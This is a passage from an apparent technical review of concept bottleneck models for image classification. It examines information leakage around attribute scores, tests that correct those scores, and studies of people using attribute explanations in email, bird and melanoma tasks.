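The accuracy above 37.5% could come from information that bypasses the attribute scores or from information within them. To separate the two, the auditors trained a linear probe to predict the species from a finished model's scores and compared the probe's accuracy with the model's.

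| Model and training labels | Own accuracy | Probe on soft scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| CBM, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding model, instance-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| CBM, instance-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |

Concept embedding models give the label predictor a vector for each attribute. Their attribute scores are less accurate than the model by 7.2 points with class-level labels and 15.3 points with instance-level labels. Probes on the vectors recovered most or all of the difference, so the vectors contained the information missing from the scores.

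A strict CBM predicts labels only from its scores, so its 3.6-point gap with class-level labels probably comes from differences between the probe and the model's own label predictor. The 7.2-point gap may include a similar error, but the 15.3-point gap is probably too large to explain this way, since the CBM's gap with the same labels is only 1.0 point.

With class-level labels, rounding the scores removed almost no species information. The rounded scores still nearly match the species' attribute list, so on CUB a hard bottleneck doesn't prevent a model from recognising the species first.

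### Shrinking the visible patch

To find out how species information gets into the scores, the auditors restricted the receptive field, the area of the photograph that can influence one of the network's features. This area covers most or all of the image in ResNet-50, but only a small square of fixed size in BagNet, a network designed to restrict it. The auditors' model computes each attribute's score at every position and keeps the highest, so with BagNet a "curved beak" score comes from a single patch. Except in the last row of the table, they trained the model only on class-level attribute labels. They then fitted a probe to the scores.

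| Visible patch | Share of image | Attribute accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | most or all | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 2.2% | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 0.6% | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 0.2% | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels, joint training | 2.2% | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Going from ResNet-50 to the 33-pixel patch lowered species accuracy by 29 points but attribute accuracy by only 5. Most of the lost species information therefore came from outside the patch and was not needed to match the attribute labels. Joint training then raised the accuracy of identifying species from the scores from 42.8% to 55.0%, but lowered the accuracy of the attribute scores themselves from 90.4% to 70.6%.

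These figures don't measure how much accuracy is lost by making an explanation faithful. Small patches make it harder to recognise shapes and patterns, so part of the fall to 15.9% comes from attributes that the model can no longer detect. Replacing the network may change more than the patch size, and the auditors didn't test every combination of design choices. For instance, they tested joint training only with the 33-pixel patch. The 42.8% and the 37.5% reference, though close, come from different annotations. With instance-level training labels, the same model's scores supported only 25.2%.

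Raman and colleagues had found that a network's depth mattered more than its receptive field in determining how far tampering could shift a score. This doesn't contradict the audit, which measured how much information the score carries about the species.

Species information can also enter through the overall size of the scores. An ordinary CBM computes each score as

length of feature vector × length of weight vector × cosine of the angle between them

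Only the angle shows how well the image matches a particular attribute. But in the auditors' CBM, the lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores, and a long feature vector raised many scores at once. When the auditors fixed both lengths at 1, attribute accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%.

### The head as a proxy for other parts

The auditors knew from the 33-pixel patch exactly where each score came from, so they didn't need a saliency map. In images 224 pixels wide, they counted a location as correct if the centre of the patch was within about 34 pixels of the named part.

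| Part named by the attribute | Correct with class-level labels | Correct with instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model often used the head as evidence for attributes of the body, wings and tail. The head is useful for telling species apart, and the species determines every attribute label, so a patch of the head can predict them all. With instance-level labels, the model relied on this shortcut less but still located tails and legs poorly. The test covers only attributes that the model correctly predicted as present, on parts that were visible.

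The auditors then blurred the part that each attribute describes. In the 33-pixel model with class-level labels, whose scores range from −1 to 1, this lowered the attribute's score by 0.437 on average. Blurring a random area lowered it by about 0.08, and blurring an unrelated part lowered it by 0.28. The drop from blurring the described part was 0.755 for parts of the head and only 0.135 for other parts. These results suggest that the scores respond to local evidence, but often to the wrong part.

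In the concept embedding model, whose scores range from 0 to 1, blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.034, compared with about 0.031 for an unrelated part. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of the cases, even though the scores that are supposed to explain the prediction hardly changed. The two models' scores can't be compared directly because their scales differ, and a small change in a probability near 1 can correspond to a larger change in the underlying logit. Neither point explains why blurring the named part lowered the score only slightly more than blurring an unrelated one.

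*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that matches each part of an image to the most similar of its learned prototypes and takes the attributes from that prototype. To inspect the basis for an attribute score, a person can view the prototype as a picture and check whether its attributes fit. The method needs a way to divide the image into parts, but on CUB, as the auditors point out, the model treats the whole image as one part, so a matching prototype is no evidence that the score for "curved beak" depends on the beak.

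## Tests that correct the attribute scores

Correcting the attribute scores tests the label predictor f, whereas hiding part of a photograph tests g, the network that produces the scores. An evaluator replaces a few predicted scores with the true attribute values, has the model recompute the label and records the task accuracy, then repeats this with more attributes until all are corrected. Plotting accuracy against the number of corrected attributes gives an *intervention curve*. The curve should rise if the label follows from the attribute scores, and it is flat for a network with separate outputs for attributes and label.

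### Corrections on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues drew these curves for their knee and bird models. On the x-rays, they corrected the ten attributes in a fixed order, starting with the one that had helped most when corrected alone on validation images. Correcting two attributes reduced the error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

Corrections helped the independent CBM most. It was slightly less accurate than the sequential and joint CBMs with no corrections, but the most accurate with all ten attributes corrected. Only the independent scheme trains the label predictor f on true attribute values, which are what the corrections supply.

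Corrections can also make a model worse. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with λ = 0.01, which gave attribute errors little weight, replacing its attribute scores with the true values slightly increased the label error. The effect of corrections also depends on the form of f. A linear label predictor benefited less than the small three-layer network, although the two were about equally accurate before correction, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

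On the birds, the researchers corrected attributes in groups, such as all the wing colours, in random order. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups. The independently trained model again gained the most, and the joint model, which had been the most accurate bird CBM, did not benefit. One possible reason is that the sequential and joint models use unbounded logits, so there is no obvious value for "present". The researchers used the 95th percentile of the training logits for "present" and the 5th for "absent". A joint model that used probabilities responded better to corrections but had a higher error, 22.4%.

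### What a rising curve shows

A rising curve shows that f uses the scores in roughly the way their names suggest. It provides little evidence about grounding, because each correction discards the score that g produced. Suppose a crest score responds to foliage. Once the evaluator overwrites it, the model does as well as one whose score had responded to the crest. In a strict bottleneck with every attribute corrected, g has no influence, so the end of the curve measures only how well f predicts labels from true attributes. Poor scores can make the curve steeper, since they leave more errors to correct.

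The bird curves have a further weakness. Koh and colleagues took the corrected values from the class-level lists, and each species has its own list, so someone who enters all the values has in effect given the model the species. They made some allowance for parts hidden in a photograph, but they call the results optimistic because real experts make mistakes and birds of one species can differ.

Mistaken corrections can remove much of the benefit. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested this on a synthetic robot-classification task. An ordinary CBM was 83.9% accurate without corrections. Correcting at most one attribute per robot raised this to 95.2% if the corrections were perfect, 89.8% if they came from the benchmark's "expert" and 84.7% if they came from a language model. Some designs did not benefit even from perfect corrections. The accuracy of an energy-based model fell from 86.9% to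 83.4% after one correction. Another model represented "present" and "absent" by two nearly identical vectors, so swapping one for the other hardly changed the input to f.

The curve is also an average, which can hide harm to individual images. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports an intervention that raises the score of every attribute labelled as present. Accuracy on CUB rose from 76.46% to 83.16%. The intervention corrected 60.67% of the original errors (roughly 830 photographs) but made 9.92% of the originally correct predictions wrong (roughly 440), for a net gain of 388.

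Models with a lot of leakage can have rising curves, so Galliamov and colleagues aren't justified in treating the steadily rising curves of their models as a sign of minimal leakage. In Espinosa Zarlenga's comparison of several designs on CUB with 22 attributes, concept embedding models and CBMs with a small side channel responded to corrections about as well as an independently trained strict CBM, or better.

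Entering false values gives a stricter test. If information bypasses the attributes, the label should change little whether the values entered are correct or false. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models whose internal evidence for each attribute was better separated and more concentrated improved more with correct values and worsened more with false ones. The larger loss is evidence that the label depends on the attributes, because a model that is merely unharmed by corrections would not show it. But this test also overwrites the scores, so it can't show which part of the image they came from.

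### Accuracy with an incomplete list

Corrections can raise a strict CBM's accuracy only as far as the true attributes allow, which may not be far if the list is short. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of several designs with full and reduced lists. For the reduced lists, they kept a random quarter of the attributes for CUB and a random tenth for the animal dataset AwA2. The table gives accuracy without corrections.

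| Model | CUB, full list | CUB, reduced | AwA2, full list | AwA2, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box classifier | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Strict CBM, joint training | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| CBM with unnamed extra values | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |

The strict CBM lost 14.5 points on CUB and 11.2 on AwA2. The two designs that let other information reach f lost at most 2.3 points, so most of their accuracy doesn't depend on the attributes the researchers removed.

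### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 position paper argues that developers should accept some leakage for this reason. The paper calls leakage *benign* if it supplies the missing information and the model still responds to corrections.

The definition divides the model's representation of each attribute into the part that a correction overwrites, C̄ᵢ, and a remainder, Rᵢ. All the remainders together are R. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

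- *Sufficiency*: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The remainder contains everything the image adds about the label beyond the true attributes.
- *Localization*: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ), where "−i" means all attributes except i. Given everything else in the representation, the part that a correction overwrites adds as much about the label as the true attribute adds to the other true attributes.

The four species differ in wing colour and crest. If only wing colour has a name, a side channel that carries the crest satisfies both sufficiency and localization, because it supplies one bit and the wing score supplies the other. If the side channel also carries wing colour, sufficiency still holds but localization fails. The wing score then adds 0 bits instead of 1, and correcting it may not change f's output.

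To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = average of L(f(g(x with all attributes corrected)), y)

For each training image, the developer replaces every attribute score with its true value, keeps the unnamed values computed from the image, and measures the label error. The model can reduce this error only by using the true values and whatever information the unnamed values add. Independent training is the extreme case, in which f learns only from corrected attributes.

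Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising this term achieves sufficiency as far as possible, if f is flexible enough and localization already holds. There is no such proof for localization. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it arises because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading an attribute where the corrected value appears is simpler for f than encoding it again elsewhere is for g. In an experiment that supports this, Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 units in a black-box classifier and trained it with the extra term but no penalty for attribute errors. The units came to predict their attributes with an average AUC of 0.81, and correcting them improved the label. Training still used the annotations, because the extra term inserts the true attribute values.

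### A model with 500 unnamed units

The main experiment is the earlier comparison, on CUB with 22 attributes, between a strict, independently trained CBM and a model with 500 unnamed units. The second model was trained with the extra term.

| | Strict CBM | 500 unnamed units, with the term |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average attribute AUC | 0.939 | 0.937 |

The two models detected the attributes about equally well, but the one with the side channel responded better to corrections. Without the extra term, a side channel of this size had made the model almost unresponsive to them.

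Espinosa Zarlenga then asked whether the two label predictors, both linear, use the attributes in the same way. For each species, the test counts how many of the five inputs with the largest weights are the same in both models. The average was 4.31. Two strict CBMs that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.45, while a side-channel model trained without the term shared only 2.01 with the strict CBM. The result also holds for other numbers of inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga asked why anyone who considers the strict model interpretable should not say the same of the side-channel model trained with the term.

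One answer is that the overlap leaves out the rest of the decision. A weight's contribution also depends on the input value it multiplies. Attribute scores are at most 1, but the unnamed values have no such limit. A weight of 2 on "crest" contributes at most 2, while a weight of 0.1 on an unnamed unit with a value of 30 contributes 3. Many small weights can also add up. So both models could have the same five largest weights even if the unnamed units decide most labels in one of them. Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score measures this directly by counting how many labels stay the same when the side channel is fixed.

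The intervention curves show that the label responds to the attributes, but the unnamed units could still have a large influence on it. The accuracy figures suggest that they do, since the model with these units is right 25.7 points more often than the model without them, while the two detect the attributes almost equally well.

Missing attributes may not cause the whole 25.7-point gap. Parisini and colleagues reached 83.6% accuracy from the true values of 22 CUB attributes. If the two sets of 22 are comparable, accuracy well above 47.6% is possible with the listed attributes alone, and the side channel partly compensates for poor attribute detection. Better detection could then recover some of the accuracy without leakage.

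Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that the side-channel model's explanations are partial, but replies that a strict model can't fully explain its predictions either when the list is incomplete. This reply confuses explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why the model chose that label. A strict CBM with 22 attributes lacks the information to explain the first, but its scores fully account for its own decision, provided that they measure the attributes they are named after. The side-channel model is more often right, but its attribute scores don't fully account for its decisions. The choice between the models depends on whether the user needs a complete account of the decision or mainly an accurate label that responds to corrections.

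### Harmful partial corrections

The extra training term covers only the case in which someone corrects every attribute, but in practice a person will correct only a few. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, shows that benign leakage as defined above doesn't guarantee that corrections help.

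The proof uses one named attribute C and one missing attribute U, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The quantity to predict is Y = C + bU, where b > 1. The model's attribute score Ĉ is occasionally wrong. Its side channel stores whether Ĉ and U differ, so f has to compare the side channel with Ĉ to recover U.

Let b = 3 and let both attributes be 1, so the right answer is 4. If the model wrongly predicts Ĉ = 0, the side channel records "different". The label predictor f decodes U as 1 and outputs 0 + 3 = 3, which is off by 1. If a person then corrects Ĉ to 1, the side channel still records "different", so f wrongly decodes U as 0 and outputs 1, which is off by 3.

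In this construction, localization holds exactly, and sufficiency can be made to hold arbitrarily closely by making the model's mispredictions of C rare enough. The harm, measured as squared error, can still be arbitrarily large because b can be. However, the answer is wrong both before and after the correction, so accuracy doesn't change. The example also has only one attribute, so the extra training term would penalise this failure.

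With several attributes, the term leaves the intermediate steps unprotected. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a second term, which penalises any single correction that increases the label error:

L_mono = average of max(0, error after one more correction − error before it)

If correcting the crest raises the error from 0.50 to 0.53, the penalty is 0.03, and if it lowers the error, the penalty is zero. During training, the developer samples a random number of corrections in random order, then adds one more. Training on the penalty adjusts f and the side channel but not the attribute scores, so it can't reduce the penalty by making those scores worse.

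They first tested both terms on synthetic data with five named attributes and two to fifteen missing ones, where they could check all 120 orders in which the named attributes can be corrected. With neither term, 84% of the orders gave worse results at some point than making no corrections. The first term mainly reduced harm after all the corrections, and the second mainly reduced harm at the steps before that.

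For CUB, they made 80 lists of 50 attributes and trained three models per list, each with 32 unnamed units. They used the annotations of individual photographs and corrected the attribute scores in 512 random orders. The error is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln(probability given to the right species).

| Training | Accuracy without corrections | Change in error, all corrected | Largest increase along the way | Orders with a harmful step |
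|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither term | 77.94% | +0.0198 | not given | not given |
| L_int | 78.21% | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
| L_int and L_mono | 78.11% | not given | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

Even a tiny increase in error puts an order in the 91.2%, because an order counts as harmful if the error at any intermediate point exceeds the starting error by more than 0.00000001. The largest increase, 0.0054, corresponds to a typical fall in the right species' probability from 0.700 to about 0.696. These errors are averages over all test photographs, so the effect on a single photograph could be much larger, as the 440 spoiled predictions in the multimodal model suggest.

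The small benefit of corrections is more troubling than the small harm. With the first term, correcting all 50 attributes lowered the error by only 0.0019, which would raise a probability of 0.700 to about 0.701. The curves rise far more when the corrected values come from class-level lists. Noisy annotations may explain part of the difference, since a mistaken "true" value can't help much. The unnamed units may also carry so much information about the species that the attributes add little. In either case, corrections may do no harm only because they hardly affect the model.

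Verghese and colleagues also found that corrections did more harm when the list of attributes explained less of the label. They suggest that f learns to rely on combinations of attribute scores and unnamed values that occur together in training, and that a correction breaks these combinations. This can happen even with a complete list if someone corrects one attribute score and leaves a related one wrong.

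### Leakage poisoning

Corrections would be most valuable when the image is unusual, such as a noisy x-ray that a radiologist can still read. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that models with leakage respond worst to corrections on such images. They trained models on clean images, added noise to the test images by turning scattered pixels black or white, and then corrected the attributes.

With every attribute corrected, a strict CBM was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because f receives the same true values in both cases. A concept embedding model was still much less accurate on the noisy images. Correcting an attribute in this model selects a vector, such as the one for "crest present", but the network computes that vector from the image. If the vector is (2, 1) for a clean photograph and noise changes it to (−3, 5), confirming the crest gives f (−3, 5), which may be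 unlike anything in its training data. The researchers call this problem *leakage poisoning*. The unnamed information that improves accuracy on ordinary images remains after correction and makes f less accurate on unusual ones.

The position paper describes reliance on spurious cues as a problem of neural networks in general and offers no rebuttal. Leakage poisoning is more specific, because it doesn't occur in a strict CBM once someone has corrected all the attributes.

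The researchers' remedy, MixCEM, gives each attribute a fixed vector that is the same for every image and adds a part computed from the image:

vector = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × image-specific part

Here p is the predicted probability that the attribute is present and H(p) is its entropy in bits. The image-specific part keeps 92% of its size at p = 0.99 and disappears at p = 0.5. Predictions tend to be less certain on noisy images, so the model relies more on the fixed vectors there. Training also includes a loss term for the label error when f receives only the fixed vectors for the true attributes. Image-specific parts are randomly dropped during training so that f learns to work without them.

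The benchmark is a classifier that receives only the corrected attributes. A model that scores below it after a correction would be more accurate if it ignored the image and used only those attributes. On noisy images, MixCEM stayed near or above the benchmark on all six tasks except CIFAR-10 and, for part of the curve, CelebA. With a tenth of the AwA2 attributes, its accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher than the concept embedding model's. On clean images, its accuracy was within about two points of the best attribute model's on most tasks, including CUB with the reduced attribute list, where it scored 74.5%.

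Without corrections, noise still lowers accuracy sharply. On the reduced CUB task, MixCEM and the concept embedding model both exceed 74% accuracy on clean photographs, but with 5% of the pixels corrupted, MixCEM's accuracy was 29.7% and the concept embedding model's was 24.1%. Corrections don't always restore MixCEM's clean accuracy when attributes are missing. If the noise also hides an attribute from the expert, no one can correct it, so the image-specific part may continue to cause errors.

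## Studies of people using attribute explanations

Studies with people are needed to find out whether attribute explanations help them. Tests that correct the attribute scores simulate an ideal user, who enters the dataset's value for each attribute chosen for correction. A real person may overlook a wrong score, change a right one or ignore the attributes. A faithful explanation doesn't help someone who can't read the hundreds of contributions it lists, and an unfaithful one can still be convincing. For example, a crest score that responds to foliage can seem right when the bird does have a crest.

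A person who sees the model's output can be more or less accurate than the model alone. Many studies also measure confidence (how sure people are of their own answers) and trust (how much they believe the model). More confidence or trust is an improvement only if it is warranted, and extra trust does harm when the model is wrong.

### Emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, by Bogani, Debole and colleagues, reports two studies with 705 participants and 6,959 classifications. In one, people classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate, and in the other, they classified photographs from CUB as Le Conte's sparrow or Savannah sparrow. The researchers expected emails to be familiar but their attributes, such as "operational tone", to be open to interpretation. They expected most people not to know the sparrow species but to be able to see attributes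 such as a striped chest.

Each study used an independently trained CBM with six attributes and a linear label predictor. Every participant classified ten items without feedback, and the model had classified eight of the ten correctly. The first group worked unaided, and the second saw the model's label. The third saw the label and six boxes, one for each attribute, which were blue if the model had detected the attribute. The fourth could also click a box to switch its attribute on or off and see whether the label changed.

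| Support | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed attributes | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable attributes | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of support improved accuracy significantly, and the differences among them were not significant. When the model's label was wrong, people who saw fixed attributes rejected it and answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). Such emails made up a fifth of the total, so this 13-point gain adds only 2.6 points to overall accuracy.

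On sparrows, people shown the label with attributes were significantly more accurate than people given no support, while people shown only the label were not. However, neither attribute group was significantly more accurate than the label-only group, which weakens the evidence that the attributes helped.

In both studies, people who saw attributes were slightly more accurate than the model, which scored 80% on the same items. But the researchers had deliberately included more of the email model's mistakes than usual, and that model was 92.3% accurate on its full test set. The results for fixed attributes imply that people were right about 87% of the time when the model was right and 68% when it was wrong. At those rates, they would classify about 85% of ordinary emails correctly, so they would do better to accept every label the model gave. This estimate is rough because the researchers also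 chose emails that were hard to classify, and people may do better on ordinary ones.

These studies tested whether the explanations were useful, but there are reasons to doubt that they were faithful. On the test set, the email model detected only 7% of the emails annotated as asking the reader to open an attachment. The researchers also renamed some bird attributes to make them clearer. The network had learned "buff nape", "solid belly" and "brown crown", but participants saw "warm-colored eyebrow", "plain sides" and "crested head". If these are the same three scores, at least one was trained on the colour of a part and presented as something else.

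### What people did with editable attributes

About a third of the people who could edit attributes never did so (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the bird study). Those who did were more likely to change an attribute that disagreed with the dataset's annotation than one that agreed with it (22% versus 9% for emails, and 33% versus 5% for birds), but they left most errors in place.

At the rates seen for emails, people's changes could make the scores worse overall. Judging by the email model's published precision and recall, about 10% of its attribute detections on the test set were wrong. Out of 100 detections, people would correct about two of the ten wrong ones and change about eight of the 90 right ones. Some of those eight changes might be reasonable, because two of the researchers who annotated the study's emails agreed on only 74% of the attributes, compared with 90% for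 the bird photographs.

Changing attributes made almost no difference to accuracy on emails, where people were right 82% of the time when they changed an attribute and 83% when they didn't. On birds, they were right 88% of the time with a change and 79% without.

Bogani and colleagues then excluded the people who never changed an attribute. This raised the editable group's accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). Their claim that a CBM can help people more than a label alone depends largely on this comparison. The comparison is unfair because the remaining people in the editable group chose to engage with the model, while the label-only group still includes its least engaged members. The researchers acknowledge this but think it can't explain the whole gain, because the same exclusion had no comparable effect on emails. Their argument is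 reasonable, though effort may matter more on an unfamiliar task.

They also attribute the rise mainly to photographs that the model got wrong, where accuracy went from 60% to 65%. Accuracy on the photographs it got right rose only from 89% to 91%, but there were four times as many of them, so they contributed more to the overall rise, about 1.6 points compared with about 1.0.

Another problem with the bird study is that the researchers excluded 209 of its 551 participants, nearly all for failing attention checks. Most of those excluded had been working unaided. To refill the groups, the researchers assigned the last 151 participants to specific conditions instead of at random. Analyzing only the first 400 participants did not change the results.

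Neither study found that attributes increased trust. People who had edited attributes were less likely than the label-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice. On a seven-point scale, their median ratings were 3.5 against 4 for emails and 4 against 5 for birds. Working with the attributes may have shown them how often the model was wrong. Confidence rose only for birds, where the median was 4 out of 6 with editable attributes and 3 without support.

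Wrong attributes may also lead people to reject a correct label. For birds with fixed attributes, each additional attribute error multiplied the odds that people accepted a correct label by 0.72, which would lower a 90% chance of acceptance to about 87%. This trend was not significant by itself, but it differed significantly from the trend in the editable group, where errors had almost no effect.

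### How many attributes people can use

Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six attributes because of an earlier study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who recruited 125 people online to work with explanations of a scene classifier. Participants looked at a photograph and marked which attributes on a list were present. An interface added up the scores for four kinds of scene, and participants then had to say which kind the classifier had chosen. Three groups worked with 8, 16 and 32 attributes respectively. A fourth group saw ten example images for each kind of scene instead of attributes.

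| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Present attributes recognised | Classifier's choice predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 attributes | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 attributes | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 attributes | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |

For the attribute groups, the last column gives the share of photographs for which the attributes that participants marked gave the classifier's choice the highest score. The researchers used only photographs for which correct marks would always have led to the right answer, so participants' mistakes in recognising attributes account for the whole loss of about 36 points. An explanation that reproduces the classifier's choice perfectly when the attributes are marked correctly can still fail in use because people don't see the same attributes.

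Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32 attributes, and their study is often taken to establish it. The limit comes mainly from the second task, in which participants saw how many of the classifier's decisions an explanation could reproduce with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 attributes and chose the version they preferred. Only 6% chose 64, and 82% chose 8, 16 or 32. The researchers note that developers who need to debug a model might choose differently. In the prediction task, participants were about as accurate with 32 attributes as with 8, and no group worked with more than 32, so the results don't show a point at which performance collapses.

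Time is a more practical limit on how many attributes people can check. The group with 32 attributes spent about 1.4 seconds on each. At that speed, checking all 112 of the usual CUB attributes would take more than two and a half minutes per photograph, and checking the 1,197 attributes that some post-hoc methods use would take almost half an hour.

A model can still have hundreds of attributes if each decision depends on only a few of them, which is one reason to compare models at a small number of effective attributes. The scores still need to be checked when the list is short, because even with eight attributes, people missed more than a quarter of those that were present.

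### Dermatologists diagnosing melanoma

Doctors already use named attributes to diagnose skin cancer, so they should be better than laypeople at judging explanations that use them. Most explanations for skin cancer classifiers highlight parts of the image instead. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a review, found 26 papers on explaining these classifiers. Of these, 17 used explanations based on images and eight used text in terms that dermatologists know.

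*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that gives both kinds of explanation. The model detects attributes such as "grey patterns" or "thick reticular or branched lines" and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two that indicate melanoma. The attributes therefore determine the diagnosis, through a rule that a doctor can apply by hand. The model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) was 81%, compared with 80% for a black-box classifier with the same kind of network.

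The researchers tested the model with 116 clinicians in three phases. The clinicians first diagnosed images unaided, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis, its attributes and the regions where the model had found them. In a follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues repeated the last two phases with 76 dermatologists and tracked their eye movements.

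| Doctors' balanced accuracy | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 66.2% | not tested |
| With the model's diagnosis | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| With the diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% | 82.7% |

In a 2024 study, the model's diagnosis alone produced almost all of the improvement in clinicians' accuracy. Adding the explanation raised accuracy by a further 0.9 points, which was not significant, but it raised clinicians' confidence by 12% and their trust by 18%. They also agreed with the model slightly more often. When the model was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, which was not significant either but is consistent with the concern that explanations make people less critical.

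The clinicians trusted melanoma diagnoses more when the model named the same attributes they had. This trust is reasonable if both the doctor and the model have assessed the lesion correctly, but clinicians can also trust an explanation merely because it is familiar. The choice of attributes can also be arbitrary. The model's most common explanation for harmless moles was "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that resembles a melanoma, because one of the dermatologists who annotated the training images had chosen it for most moles. Many participants disagreed with this explanation.

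In the 2025 study, the explanation improved dermatologists' accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, which was statistically significant. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, so the gain was less than half an extra correct diagnosis per person. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Among the 25 who used a dedicated eye-tracking device instead of a webcam, the gain was 2.3 points and was not statistically significant.

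Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why the second study found an effect when the first didn't. The newer model was more accurate, and it showed only the explanation with the highest confidence, whereas the older one listed every attribute it predicted. The doctors also had less to do, because they no longer rated their confidence and trust for each image.

However, the newer model's explanations are less faithful. To train it on images without annotated attributes, the developers gave it separate outputs for the diagnosis and the attributes, so the diagnosis is no longer based on the attributes shown. The clearest gain in doctors' accuracy therefore came from a design that fails the first condition for faithfulness. The two studies differ in too many ways to conclude that faithfulness made the explanation less useful. But the result shows that an improvement in people's decisions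 is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

In both studies, the doctors saw the same images first with the diagnosis alone and then with the explanation, so part of any gain could come from looking twice. The 2025 paper cites research showing that doctors rarely recognise medical images they have seen before, but that research used radiology images. A comparison group that saw the diagnosis alone both times would have made it possible to measure the effect of a second look. The eye-tracking data show that dermatologists looked harder with explanations. When they agreed with the model, they fixed their gaze on an average of 16.7 points per image, up from 14.2 without the explanation, and when they disagreed, on 22.7, up from 19.6.

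It is less clear whether doctors benefit from editing the attributes. Bogani and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Furby and colleagues that let people with expertise in dermatology do this, but it had no group without support and none that saw only the label. Furby and colleagues also ran a separate study with lay people, using the card game Blackjack and 13 participants per condition, and found some evidence that editing helps, mostly when the model is inaccurate.

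### Whether people would give up accuracy for explanations

If an attribute model is less accurate than a black-box classifier, someone has to decide whether its explanations are worth the lost accuracy. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,475 people in seven studies. When asked only how important it is that an AI system can be explained, participants rated it highly. In the first study, which covered 20 uses of AI, the median rating was 4 on a scale from 1 to 5; it was 5 for parole decisions and 2 for organising pictures. People valued explanations more when a decision had serious consequences or allocated something scarce.

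In two of the studies, participants moved a slider to show their preference between a system that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. On average they preferred accuracy, and more so in the high-stakes cases where they had also cared most about explanations. The preference was modest, averaging only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral point in both studies, so many people must have preferred explainability.

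*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who met for five days and voted on three systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability. The jurors favoured accuracy in two healthcare scenarios. In two scenarios outside healthcare, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy, partly because explanations give people a chance to learn and do better in future.

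These preferences are weak guidance for choosing between an attribute model and a black-box classifier. Nussberger and colleagues point out that they measured attitudes and not actual choices, that their participants came only from the US and the UK, and that defining accuracy as making fewer "mistakes" may have made accuracy more attractive. The ends of their slider, such as an explainable model that is never right, are also far from the choice developers face, where the measured accuracy gap is often a few points and sometimes zero. People who would reject that extreme might accept a loss of two points, or refuse any loss for a cancer diagnosis.

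The survey's definition of "explainable", that people can know and understand how the system reaches its decision, also presupposed that the system's explanations are true. A model whose "red wing" score secretly encodes the species doesn't meet that definition, though it would appear to users to meet it.
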